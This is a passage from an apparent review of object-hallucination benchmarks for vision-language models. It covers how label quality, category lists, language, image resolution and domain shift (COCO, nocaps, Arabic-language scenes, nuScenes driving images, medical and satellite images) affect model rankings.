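Training on Visual Genome lowered the rate by less than one point on COCO and by 15 points on nocaps. Captions on nocaps also mentioned 0.24 fewer objects on average, which may account for part of the drop there. The earlier datasets also rank differently on COCO than on nocaps.

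These results share a weakness with nocaps-FOIL, where the word list mattered as much as the photographs. The new list of 139 categories is a different test from the original list of 80. Geigle and colleagues chose not to use Open Images, the source of the nocaps photographs, because its annotators had not labelled every object in every image. Missing labels are most likely to hurt the scores of models that mention more detail. Neuhaus and Hein found that correcting POPE's labels changed the ranking of 17 models on the same photographs.

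POPE has a similar problem outside COCO. Li and colleagues extended it to A-OKVQA and GQA using a segmentation program, SEEM, to label the objects, so that version differs from the original in both the dataset and the source of the labels.

### Other cultures and specialist images

Mousi and colleagues tested models on scenes that are rare in COCO, such as Middle Eastern and North African markets, clothing and food. Qwen3-VL models consistently accepted fewer false statements after a true one than Gemma-3 models did. Lan and colleagues got a similar result on POPE photographs, where the Qwen3-VL models affirmed fewer of the replaced objects than Gemma-3-12B did. But two model families would appear in the same order by chance half the time, and Mousi and colleagues did not compare their ranking with one from COCO.

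Their results also show that the language of the statements can affect the score. With the same images, models accepted more false statements in Standard Arabic than in English, and still more in dialect. Since the images were the same, the models' understanding of the language, or errors in the machine translations, must have contributed. Comparing American photographs with English questions to Egyptian photographs with Arabic questions would mix these effects with the effect of the images.

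Labels can become less certain in a new domain too. Mousi and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of the statements, and they agreed about 78% of the time on whether the image supported each one. It is harder to decide whether a weapon is a traditional khanjar or a ceremonial sword than whether a photograph contains a dog. A model could do worse on such questions because its grounding is poorer or because the correct answer is debatable.

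Driving scenes look more promising for a comparison with COCO, because both include cars, people and bicycles. In *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three small models write ten descriptions of each of 300 images from nuScenes, a driving dataset. GPT-4o checked the descriptions with the help of the dataset's labels. Long and colleagues were testing a way to choose the most reliable description, and they state that they did not intend to rank the models. They greatly reduced the images' resolution and used settings that made the answers more varied, partly to provoke hallucinations. If the models ranked differently under these conditions, the cause could as easily be the resolution, the prompt or the judge as the street scenes.

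Medical images would share even less with COCO, whose 80 categories include almost nothing a radiologist looks for in an X-ray. A medical version of POPE would need new questions and expert labels, so it would have the same format as the original but hardly any of the same items. Satellite images overlap with COCO a little more, since boats, cars and airplanes appear in both. Questions about those objects could link the two domains, as long as researchers also measured grounding by removing them from the images.
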